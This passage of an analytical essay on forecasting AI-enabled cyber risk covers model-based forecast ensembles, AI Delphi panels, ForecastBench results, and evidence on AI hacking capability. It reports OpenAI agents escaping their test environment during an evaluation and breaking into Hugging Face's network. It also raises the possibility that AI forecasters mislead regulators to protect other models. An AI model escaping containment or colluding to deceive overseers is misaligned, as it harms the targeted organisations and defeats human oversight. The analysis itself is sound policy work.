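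The short-term figures also imply a steep rise in risk. A 0.01% chance in the first year leaves 0.46 percentage points for the following three years and four months, or about 0.14 points a year, which is 14 times the first-year rate. The models may be forecasting that AI will become much more dangerous very soon, or they may have the same trouble as people in telling one tiny probability from another.

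AIRO also forecasts the cumulative harm from AI-related cyber incidents. The figures are on its dashboard rather than in the launch announcement, but the announcement explains the thresholds, each of which can be met by deaths, illness or economic damage alone. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which values a death at $2.2 million. This financial threshold is 22 times the one in the GovAI worm forecast and, unlike that one, can be met by many separate crimes together.

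### Conditioning on a future test score

For AIRO's main conditional forecasts, each model first forecasts the highest ECI score that any AI will have in six months. It then forecasts harm assuming that the actual score is above or below its median forecast. On 10 September, the median of the models' forecasts for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model also forecast harm assuming a score at its own 75th percentile, a level it gave AI a 25% chance of exceeding. Under that assumption, the forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by an ensemble factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

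The factor of 1.42 is relative to the unconditional forecast, so it is smaller than a comparison of fast with slow progress would give. The 75th percentile is the midpoint of the upper half of a model's forecast. If the risk across that half averages 1.42 times the overall risk, then by the law of total probability the risk across the lower half must average 0.58 times the overall risk. The upper half's risk would then be about 2.4 times the lower half's. LEAP's ratio between its rapid and slow scenarios for the same year was 12.5, but those scenarios are much further apart than two plausible test scores six months from now.

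If each model uses its own percentile, none has to assume a score it considers impossible. However, the four models may then be answering different questions. If one model's 75th percentile is 178 and another's is 186, the second will probably forecast a larger increase in risk, even if both expect the same harm at any given score.

A high score in March 2027 would also be a sign that AI was likely to keep improving quickly until 2030. The factor of 1.42 includes the risk from that later progress, so it does not measure how much risk a developer would avoid by holding back one model.

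The white paper released with the launch also gives preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios. Confounding can affect these forecasts, as it affects human forecasts about safeguards.

### A Delphi panel without people

Lorenz and Fritz replace the experts and the facilitator of a Delphi study with AI. Five copies of one model receive the same evidence but different personas, such as a malware analyst, a threat intelligence specialist or a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate, a plausible range and a written rationale. Another copy acts as mediator and summarises the estimates and arguments without attributing them. The five copies then revise their answers, and the researchers take the mean or median.

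Nobody can observe the true chance that a certain kind of attacker would break into a certain kind of company, so Lorenz and Fritz also tested the method on quantities they could check. They took published results from three hacking benchmarks, hid one AI agent's success rate and had the panel estimate it from the other results and a description of the agent. For BountyBench they hid the agent's rate on one type of task. The table gives the average error in percentage points for one round of five panellists, with the correlation between estimates and true values in brackets.

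| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Using the average of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 (0.97) | 6.1 (0.95) | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 (0.97) | 4.9 (0.98) | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 (0.91) | 4.9 (0.93) | 16.7 |

Most of this skill came from knowing which AI agents were strong. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations for Cybench and CyberGym fell to −0.22 and −0.40. A forecaster who only averages the remaining results will get a negative correlation, because removing a high score lowers the average. The 0.97 for BountyBench partly reflects the large differences between finding, exploiting and repairing a flaw. Within a single type of task, the average correlation was 0.71. Ranking AI agents is useful for a risk model, but it is much easier than estimating how many criminals would use them.

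The panellists also judged their own uncertainty poorly. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz compared the AI panels with human experts. In an earlier study led by Malcolm Murray, two expert panels had estimated the chance that someone could develop working malware with help from AI at five levels of capability. The two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by an average of 5.0 points, so they must have differed from the second's by at least 11.6. Opus 4.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 12.8 points and were generally higher. The models' answers were therefore plausible by human standards, but this is a loose test because the human panels disagreed so much.

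On the SaferAI ransomware scenario, the AI panels' probabilities were close to the human medians, but their estimates of the number of gangs and attacks were further away. Both panels also put the ransom too low because most panellists started from the wrong figure. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was about the second figure, but the panellists' written reasoning showed that most had started from the product of the two, $165,000. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. The researchers already knew the human answers when they reworded it, so this match is weaker evidence than a match at the first attempt would have been. Still, the written reasoning helped them find an ambiguous question, and they could rerun the panel without reconvening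 anyone.

A study of sea-level rise gave less encouraging results. For 2050 with high warming, both AI panels' estimates of the rise from melting ice sheets were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, their estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Forecasting catastrophic cyber risk presents the same difficulty of extrapolating well beyond anything on record.

The personas added little variety to the forecasts. In the ransomware study, two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points before discussion, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. Discussion reduced the difference between personas to 0.5 points, but the difference between models only to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the answers before discussion and from the differences between models. If five personas closely agree after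 discussion, the reason may simply be that they run on the same model.

### Matching superforecasters on ordinary questions

The best evidence of AI forecasting skill comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test on yes-or-no questions about real events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also qualified. In tests of whether the superforecasters were more accurate, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for the others, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy but do not establish it.

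ForecastBench has two kinds of question, which count equally towards the overall score. Dataset questions come from regularly updated figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. AI systems matched superforecasters on the dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system ranked above superforecasters on the market questions in July.

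Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but several of its criticisms are easy to verify. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. FRI lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster adds that developers test so many systems that one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

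The market questions have another problem, because the forecasters can see the market's price. FRI found earlier that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none reliably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but there is no busy market on whether AI will cause a $220 billion cyberattack, so a model has to forecast that without a good price to copy.

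Competitions have produced results similar to ForecastBench's. In early September 2026, two AI systems held the top places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a skilled forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. The writer thinks AI is now close to human performance, mainly because it can do a week of research in half an hour, but finds that it still sometimes misapplies probability and is overconfident in its reasoning. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that news articles improved models' forecasts on some subjects but worsened them on others, where the models overreacted to recent events, gave rumours too much weight or strayed from the question's definitions.

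None of the companies FRI named in its July result supplied a model to AIRO's launch ensemble. Cassi's system is also specialised. It breaks questions into parts, filters the information it finds and combines several models' forecasts. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind such systems. AIRO's models are newer than most that ForecastBench has scored, so they may now match the specialised systems, but this would still need to be shown with AIRO's own research software.

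Good scores on ordinary questions are also weak evidence that a model's very small probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model gives a 0.5% chance to each of 200 unrelated events, and the true chance is 1.5%. On average, three of the events will happen, when the model's forecasts imply one. But three or more would happen about 8% of the time even if the forecasts were correct, so 200 results would often be too few to detect a threefold error.

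### Conditional and causal questions

In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that about a year earlier FRI had tested AI models on conditional questions and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. The models did not seem to fully understand conditional questions. A forecaster can, for example, mistakenly give the chance that the condition and the event both happen, rather than the chance of the event if the condition happens.

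Models have improved since that test, and FRI's researchers expected the models' conditional forecasts to improve gradually too. They would not guess whether current models were better or worse at conditional forecasting than an average intelligent person, but they thought top superforecasters were still better than the models. A new FRI benchmark was due to measure this within a few months. Until it does, the July parity result is a poor reason to trust AIRO's factor of 1.42, because ForecastBench did not test conditional forecasting.

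Forecasts by AI models can also break the laws of probability in simpler ways. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 separately answer related questions, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. The probabilities of an event happening and not happening should add up to 100%, but the model's answers had a mean squared error of 0.047, equivalent to missing by about 22 percentage points. When exactly one of several outcomes had to occur, the equivalent miss was about 47 points.

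Averaging ten runs roughly halved these inconsistencies. Purely random errors would have shrunk by at least two-thirds, so part of the problem was systematic. Yuan and colleagues did better by training a small model to revise the answers to related questions together, using GPT-5.1's reasoning on all of them. This cut the inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Forcing the numbers to add up removed every inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8%.

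Their method handles opposites, complete sets of outcomes, and events that imply one another. It does not yet check whether P(A), P(C) and the two conditional forecasts are consistent with one another, the check AIRO's forecasts would need.

Causal forecasts are harder to score because in the real world nobody sees what would have happened under the other policy. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilisations. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts events up to turn 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities. The researchers can also copy the saved game, change one thing and play on, which lets them score forecasts of P(A|do(C)) as well as P(A).

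The experiment tested two changes: making a civilisation a republic and giving it 500 gold. The reported average gain from taking the change into account was positive but modest for all nine models compared, ranging from 0.013 to 0.062. A further test checked whether the wording alone affected the answers. Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary question, 0.165 when given a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 when given the real change of government. A higher Brier score is worse, so this is evidence that the model reacted to the content of the condition, but not that it predicted the effect well.

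Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations and have not yet released the part of the benchmark that would score ordinary conditional forecasts, so researchers cannot yet use the game to test whether models confuse prediction with causation. The computer-controlled players also follow fixed rules, unlike hackers and defenders, who adapt to each other.

Some companies already sell causal forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends one tool for "what happens if the world turns out this way" and another for choices the customer controls. Models could in principle estimate causal effects by forecasting every combination of the likely confounders, as described earlier. At least one company tries something similar, but Astral Codex Ten reports that nobody has studied how well it works.

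### When growth stops

Cyber damage can grow exponentially and then stop, as it did when a researcher triggered WannaCry's off switch. Merrill, Lee and Karger found in *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) that more capable models make worse forecasts of this kind of process over long periods.

Researchers asked models for a range of possible values at several future dates, then compared the accuracy of the ranges with each model's ECI score. On 1,339 measles outbreaks in US states between 1928 and 1962, more capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead (a rank correlation of 0.64) but less accurate 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). The main error was at the upper end of the range. The more capable models detected the growth and extrapolated it further, so their high estimates were much too high when the outbreak faded. In artificial data, the same pattern appeared when exponential growth broke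 off, but not when linear growth did.

When the researchers told models that the figures were COVID-19 cases in a named country, the more capable ones did better again, but similar information made no difference for hyperinflation. Opus 4.6 noted that Brazil might stabilise its currency but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

On the strategy game, more capable models gave worse ranges but had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions at ordinary thresholds, so those questions did not reveal the problem. AIRO asks for the probability of passing fixed thresholds rather than a range, but $220 billion of damage lies far out in the part of the distribution where the errors occurred. AIRO also uses the models with the highest ECI scores, but the models in the study scored only 114 to 155, and the newest models may behave differently.

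### Agreement between similar models

Four models that agree are less convincing than four experts who reached the same view independently. If each forecast has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error of n forecasts is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging four forecasts with unrelated errors would halve the typical error. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, a made-up figure for illustration, averaging four models would reduce the typical error by only 8%, and averaging any number of similar models would reduce it by at most 11%. AIRO's median has the same limitation.

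The models' errors are probably correlated, because the models learn from much of the same text and can find the same news. They may also find published forecasts such as LEAP's when they search, so their agreement with human experts may not be independent either. The differences between AIRO and LEAP at least suggest that the models were not just copying LEAP's forecasts.

Shared errors seem especially likely in forecasts of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten writes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. Its example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, that year. Some experts see these underestimates as one large correlated error that may not continue. If it does, the ECI score at a model's 75th percentile may turn out to be quite ordinary, and AIRO's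 "faster than expected" scenario would be close to what actually happens. Telling a model to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress does not solve this because, according to FRI's researchers, the model just raises all its AI-related estimates without working through the consequences.

AIRO's models are forecasting harm from systems like themselves. Their developers may have trained them to discuss AI risk in a certain way, and forecasts from related models may leave out the same kinds of attack. The four forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%, but a shared bias could still make all of them too low or too high. Four models are too few to show whether a company's training affects the answers.

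More worryingly, a model might deliberately give misleading forecasts to protect another model. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes using forecasters from several sources and not telling AI companies which ones are in use. That would make coordination harder, although models from different developers may still have learned from the same data.

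Abaluck would also require the models' forecasts to compare well with those of human forecasters before regulators relied on them. The comparison would use events more common than catastrophes, including smaller security incidents and the benchmark results of unreleased models. A model could do well on these and still be wrong about a $220 billion attack, but if it did badly, regulators would have no reason to believe its forecast of such an attack.

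## Whether the conditions and forecasts came true

Evaluating a conditional forecast of cyber risk requires checking when forecasters expected the condition to be met, whether it was met, and whether harm followed. If a forecaster expected a capability in 2031 and it arrived in 2026, they were wrong about the pace of AI but may still have been right about how much damage the capability would do.

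### When forecasters expected the capabilities

Halstead and Righetti report in the summary of their worm study that the median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. The body of the study gives 2032 and 2030 for the first wave of the survey. They write that both sets of dates "now appear conservative" because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about three months after the survey ended.

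Earlier models could find flaws in software but seldom turn them into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit from a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic also reported that Mythos wrote basic exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. A patch can take weeks to reach most machines, so an attacker working at that speed would have nearly all of that time to attack machines that are still unpatched.

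Mythos came close to an elite exploit in one case. It remotely took full control of machines running the FreeBSD operating system, without the user clicking anything. But FreeBSD runs on only a small fraction of servers, far fewer than the 10 million systems in the study's definition. Halstead and Righetti also point out that these are the developer's own results, produced by expert teams with very large computing budgets.

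Forecasts about the virology test had already been wrong in the same way. OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists by April 2025, within months of FRI's biorisk survey and years before most participants expected, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. AI had probably also met another of the survey's conditions by giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

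People who expect fast AI progress have made better forecasts, though not about hacking. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exact on two of five benchmarks. On Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles used in SaferAI's attack models, they expected the best score to rise from 35% to 62%, but it reached 82%. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

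The longest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
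|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

General progress in AI contributed to all four results, so they are better evidence of one large misjudgement than of four separate ones. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four. Participants did not underestimate technology in general. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 by a factor of at least 30.

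Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. This is a reason to be wary of the LEAP panel's forecasts of cybercrime losses, which fall below the recent trend. Short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risks, so it does not help determine whether optimists or pessimists about catastrophe are right.

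A mistake about when a capability will arrive affects the overall forecast of harm more directly than the conditional forecasts. The median superforecaster put the risk of a $10 billion worm at 5% with no further AI progress and 15% with Elite Exploit Uplift. Ignoring the cases in between, someone who gives the capability a 10% chance of arriving should put the overall risk at 6%. If the right figure was 60%, the overall risk should have been 11%, even with the same conditional forecasts. The conditional forecasts may still be poor if whatever led people to underestimate AI also led them to misjudge how attackers and defenders would use it.

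### What AI can now do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over by itself. In April 2026 Mythos became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. A newer version succeeded in six of ten the following month, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten.

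AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the hardest so far, a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. From these results, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is above about 78%, with 95% confidence.

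The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, on a range that had taken five months to build.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might improve it. But other features of the test made the attack easier. The network had only automated protection, some Windows security features were off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. The result may therefore be a minimum for the models' skill but not for their success against a real organisation. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in Infosecurity Magazine's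 *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

Tests on real products also indicate rapid progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any challenge at the top level of difficulty. In September 2026, OpenAI named Astra its first model with Critical cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. At the start of 2025 it had rated the cyber risk of its models as low, although it has revised the framework since.

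AI agents have also broken into real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how the AI found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and entered the company's working network. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. No criminal or state directed it, so it is evidence about capability but offers little evidence about how many people would be willing to launch such an attack.

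Human attackers are also using AI. In autumn 2026 the European Commission, Canada and the UK all disclosed AI-assisted attacks on government systems. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX against the Commission. ARTEX is a free tool that lets a language model run an attack largely by itself. Microsoft has found hackers linked to China and North Korea using the same tool. Canada's government said that many of the methods were well known, and that AI mainly helped attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster.

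### Whether the worm study's condition has been met

Elite Exploit Uplift concerns how many moderately skilled hackers could write elite exploits with AI's help, and none of the evidence above measures that.

The gap remains even in tests of downloadable models, which come closer to the study's assumption about release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tests an open-weight model on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether models can write complete exploits. The testers supply the flaw, but a hacker writing an elite exploit also has to find one.

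| Evidence | What it covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's Zero Energy range | A model working alone against one simulated network | Human hackers, and an exploit that works on over 10 million systems |
| Irregular's tests | A model attacking real products | Human hackers, and a check for all four elite properties |
| ExploitBench | Writing an exploit for a known flaw | Human hackers, and finding the flaw |
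| OpenAI's Critical rating | The company's judgement against its own threshold | A success rate among moderately skilled hackers |
| Hugging Face attack | Many agents breaking into one company | Human hackers, and an exploit with the required reach |

The capability could still be close. If a model can write an elite exploit without help, the user's skill hardly matters, and the share of hackers who succeed could jump from almost none to nearly all of those with access. Halstead and Righetti thought nobody had met the condition, because no developer had released a Mythos-level model without strong safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that an open-weight version without safeguards would meet it. They had not studied mid-2026 models in depth, and their assessment predates GPT-6 Astra.

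Safeguards also limit how much of a model's skill its users can draw on. Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *path to astra*. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated ones may trigger the company's monitoring, so we can't work out from the refusal rate alone how many hackers would get the help they need over three months.

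Researchers could test this with a trial, but 40 hackers working three months each would amount to ten years of skilled work. If ten of them succeeded, the 95% interval for the true share of hackers who could succeed would still run from about 14% to 40%, which includes the threshold. The researchers would also have ten exploits, each effective against more than 10 million systems, and would have to keep them secret until the software makers had fixed the flaws.

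The date in the condition causes a separate problem. The hypothetical study was supposed to report at the end of 2025, when AI was still weak at writing exploits, so the condition was not met. The comparison scenario was not met either, because AI progressed a great deal in 2026. The actual outcome falls between the two scenarios, and nobody asked for forecasts of intermediate cases. The forecasts for both scenarios are therefore void, whether or not worms appear before the end of the year.

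The forecasts can still serve as estimates of how much the capability would multiply the risk, but applying them to a later year requires care. Anthropic gave about 150 vetted organisations early access to Mythos, so software they have already searched and repaired may have fewer vulnerabilities in 2027 than respondents imagined for 2026. But AI is now much better at the other steps of an attack, which could make each exploit more dangerous. A risk ratio of three from 2025 might therefore be too high or too low. Asking about "the twelve months after a study finds this result" would have kept the question open, and respondents could have updated their answers as defences changed.

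### Questions about harm that have resolved

A few forecasting questions about AI-enabled attacks are unconditional and can be scored. On Metaculus, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether such a disaster, widely attributed to an AI cyberattack, would happen before 2025. The 84 forecasters put the chance at about 1%, and it did not happen. They were right to think it unlikely, but someone who said 5% would also have expected a "no" 19 times out of 20.

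The threshold was much lower in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). A two-hour outage or a loss of just over $1 million could qualify, and so could an attack in which AI only wrote the phishing messages. But the attack had to disrupt critical infrastructure in one of 19 countries before 1 July 2026, and a government or an established security company had to link it to a state. The question opened in December 2025, was answered by 67 forecasters and resolved "no".

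The crowd's final forecast before the question closed was 4%. Little time remained for an attack by then, so this figure is not an estimate of the risk over the full six months. It may partly reflect doubt about whether someone would link an earlier attack to a state.

The attacks on governments became public only after the question had closed. Even with a later deadline, it is unclear which of them would have counted:

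- The European Commission's case would not, because the rules covered individual countries and left out the EU as a body.
- Canada took its export-permit system offline after a breach, but named no attacker, according to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026). The rules also excluded disruption caused only by defensive measures.
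- The British prime minister said that AI tools had enabled an attack that forced some welfare services offline. That would meet the requirements for AI and disruption, but still leave the link to a state.

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a much larger loss that raises further problems of definition. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that they got into an employee's computer through a fake recruitment process, then used the company's own AI tool to gain control of two other engineers' devices. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies responsibility. The previous record for a cryptocurrency theft was $1.5 billion, according to Yaffe-Bellany and Volz in *Cyber Heist*.

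The loss and the FBI's statement would probably have satisfied RAND's rules on those two points. Forecasters could still have argued about whether an international cryptocurrency exchange is part of a particular country's critical infrastructure, and whether the AI tool played a substantial role. The hackers relied heavily on deception and malware, and might have reached the other devices without AI.

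The theft would not count in the worm study, because nothing spread from machine to machine destroying data. It also falls short of $10 billion, and Binance says about $2.85 billion of the assets have been frozen or intercepted. But it shows that a single attack with some help from AI can cost billions of dollars without being a worm.

Official warnings are harder to score. For example, the NCSC warned in its annual report that repeated AI-powered attacks on UK infrastructure are likely within two years, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

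### How little one quiet year shows

Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of a $10 billion worm at 5% and another at 15%, and a year passes without one. The chance of such a year is 95% if the lower figure is right and 85% if the higher one is. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with equal confidence in the two should now give the lower figure a probability of

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%

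A longer quiet period would be more informative, but only slowly:

| Years without a worm | Chance if the annual risk is 5% | Chance if it is 15% | Confidence in 5%, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| 5 | 77% | 44% | 64% |
| 10 | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 27 | 25% | 1% | 95% |

A worm in the first year would be three times as likely at an annual probability of 15% as at 5%, so seeing one would raise confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 75%. Ten years without one would lower that confidence from 50% by about as much.

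The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same every year. AISI's hardest range was built and solved in less than eight months, so capabilities change too quickly for anyone to collect 27 years of evidence about one level. Less severe incidents provide evidence sooner. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026. A rise to 120 would be hard to explain by chance and would be evidence that attacks were becoming more common, though the probability of a $10 billion worm might not rise by the same proportion.

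## How the forecasts enter decisions

A conditional forecast can estimate how much damage a capability would add. Someone deciding whether to restrict a model also has to estimate the chance that the model has the capability, how much the restriction would reduce the damage, how long that reduction would last, and what downsides the restriction would have.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer has built a model that may let moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits. All the figures in this example are invented. Forecasters expect worms to do $5 billion more damage a year if the capability is widely available, which is in the middle of the GovAI study's range of $1 billion to $10 billion. The developer's tests suggest a 30% chance that the model has the capability. Limiting access to vetted users would halve the added risk for six months. The expected benefit is

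$5 billion × 0.3 × 0.5 years × 0.5 = $375 million

Only the $5 billion comes from the conditional forecast. The final 0.5 has to be the causal effect of the restriction, so a forecast affected by the confounding described earlier would give the wrong answer.

Suppose the restriction costs $50 million a month in lost sales and slower work by legitimate users, or $300 million in total. It is then worth $75 million more than it costs. The table shows how far each input would have to fall, with the others unchanged, before the restriction cost more than it was worth.

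| Input | Value used | Break-even value | Plausible range | Benefit across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added damage per year | $5 billion | $4 billion | $1–10 billion | $75–750 million |
| Chance the model has the capability | 30% | 24% | 5–90% | $63 million–$1.1 billion |
| Share of added risk removed | 50% | 40% | 10–90% | $75–675 million |

The most important input here is the chance that the model has the capability, because it has the widest range on both sides of its break-even value. The formula alone does not make any input more important than another, since a 10% change in any of them changes the benefit by 10%.

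The length of the window does not affect this choice, because each month of restriction brings $62.5 million in benefits and costs $50 million. The length would matter if the cost were a single payment. For example, a $300 million engineering project would need at least 4.8 months of reduced risk to recover its cost.

The developer can also pay to learn more before deciding. The restriction is worth $1.25 billion if the model has the capability and nothing otherwise. A perfect and immediate test would let the developer restrict the model only when necessary, for an expected gain of 30% × ($1.25 billion − $300 million), or $285 million. That is $210 million more than restricting it without a test. A three-month trial would finish halfway through the window, but would still be worth up to $105 million if the developer kept the model restricted in the meantime. At $300,000 per year of skilled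 work, the trial with 40 hackers described earlier would cost about $3 million.

Some changes to the example reverse the decision, so that the developer should release the model without the restriction. If there is a 40% chance that a competitor immediately publishes an equally capable model, making the restriction useless, the expected benefit drops to $225 million. If, instead, unrestricted access would have helped defenders prevent $100 million of damage, the cost of the restriction rises to $400 million.

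The $5 billion could also represent different risks, such as frequent moderate losses or a 5% annual chance of a $100 billion attack. The expected benefit is the same, but a government worried about extreme losses might pay more to prevent the large attack. The developer loses sales, while most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have been victims. A company that considers only its own profits may therefore reject a restriction that is good for society.

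### Thresholds and releases at AI companies

AI companies' published safety frameworks usually set thresholds that trigger further testing or safeguards, without estimating the harm in monetary terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains the options. The forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

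| Threshold | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power used in training | More computing power does not always mean more risk |
| Capability | What the model can do | Tests may miss the abilities most closely related to risk |
| Outcome | AI's contribution to a specified attack | Realistic and comprehensive scenarios are hard to write |
| Risk | Likelihood or severity of harm | Future risks are hard to estimate reliably |

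The calculation above would support a risk threshold, but companies mostly use capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum considers a better guide to risk than computing power and easier to measure than risk itself. As of January 2026, its members' cyber thresholds typically concern AI that greatly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or that carries out whole attacks by itself.

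None of those thresholds includes a numerical probability of harm. Google DeepMind's comes closest. It refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical is therefore a documented use of a capability threshold, but not of a damage forecast.

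A conditional forecast could help a company decide where to put a capability threshold. In the worked example, restricting the model becomes worthwhile once the chance that it has the capability reaches 24%, so a company that waited for proof would act too late. Halstead and Righetti's own recommendation is less precise. They think their results make an initial case for testing whether models help people write elite exploits, and for considering safeguards if they do.

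They also recommend that developers designing capability thresholds count expected costs for only about six to 12 months after release. In the worked example, extending the window from six months to 12 would double the benefit to $750 million. Extending it to five years would raise the benefit to $3.75 billion, but only if the restriction kept halving the risk throughout.

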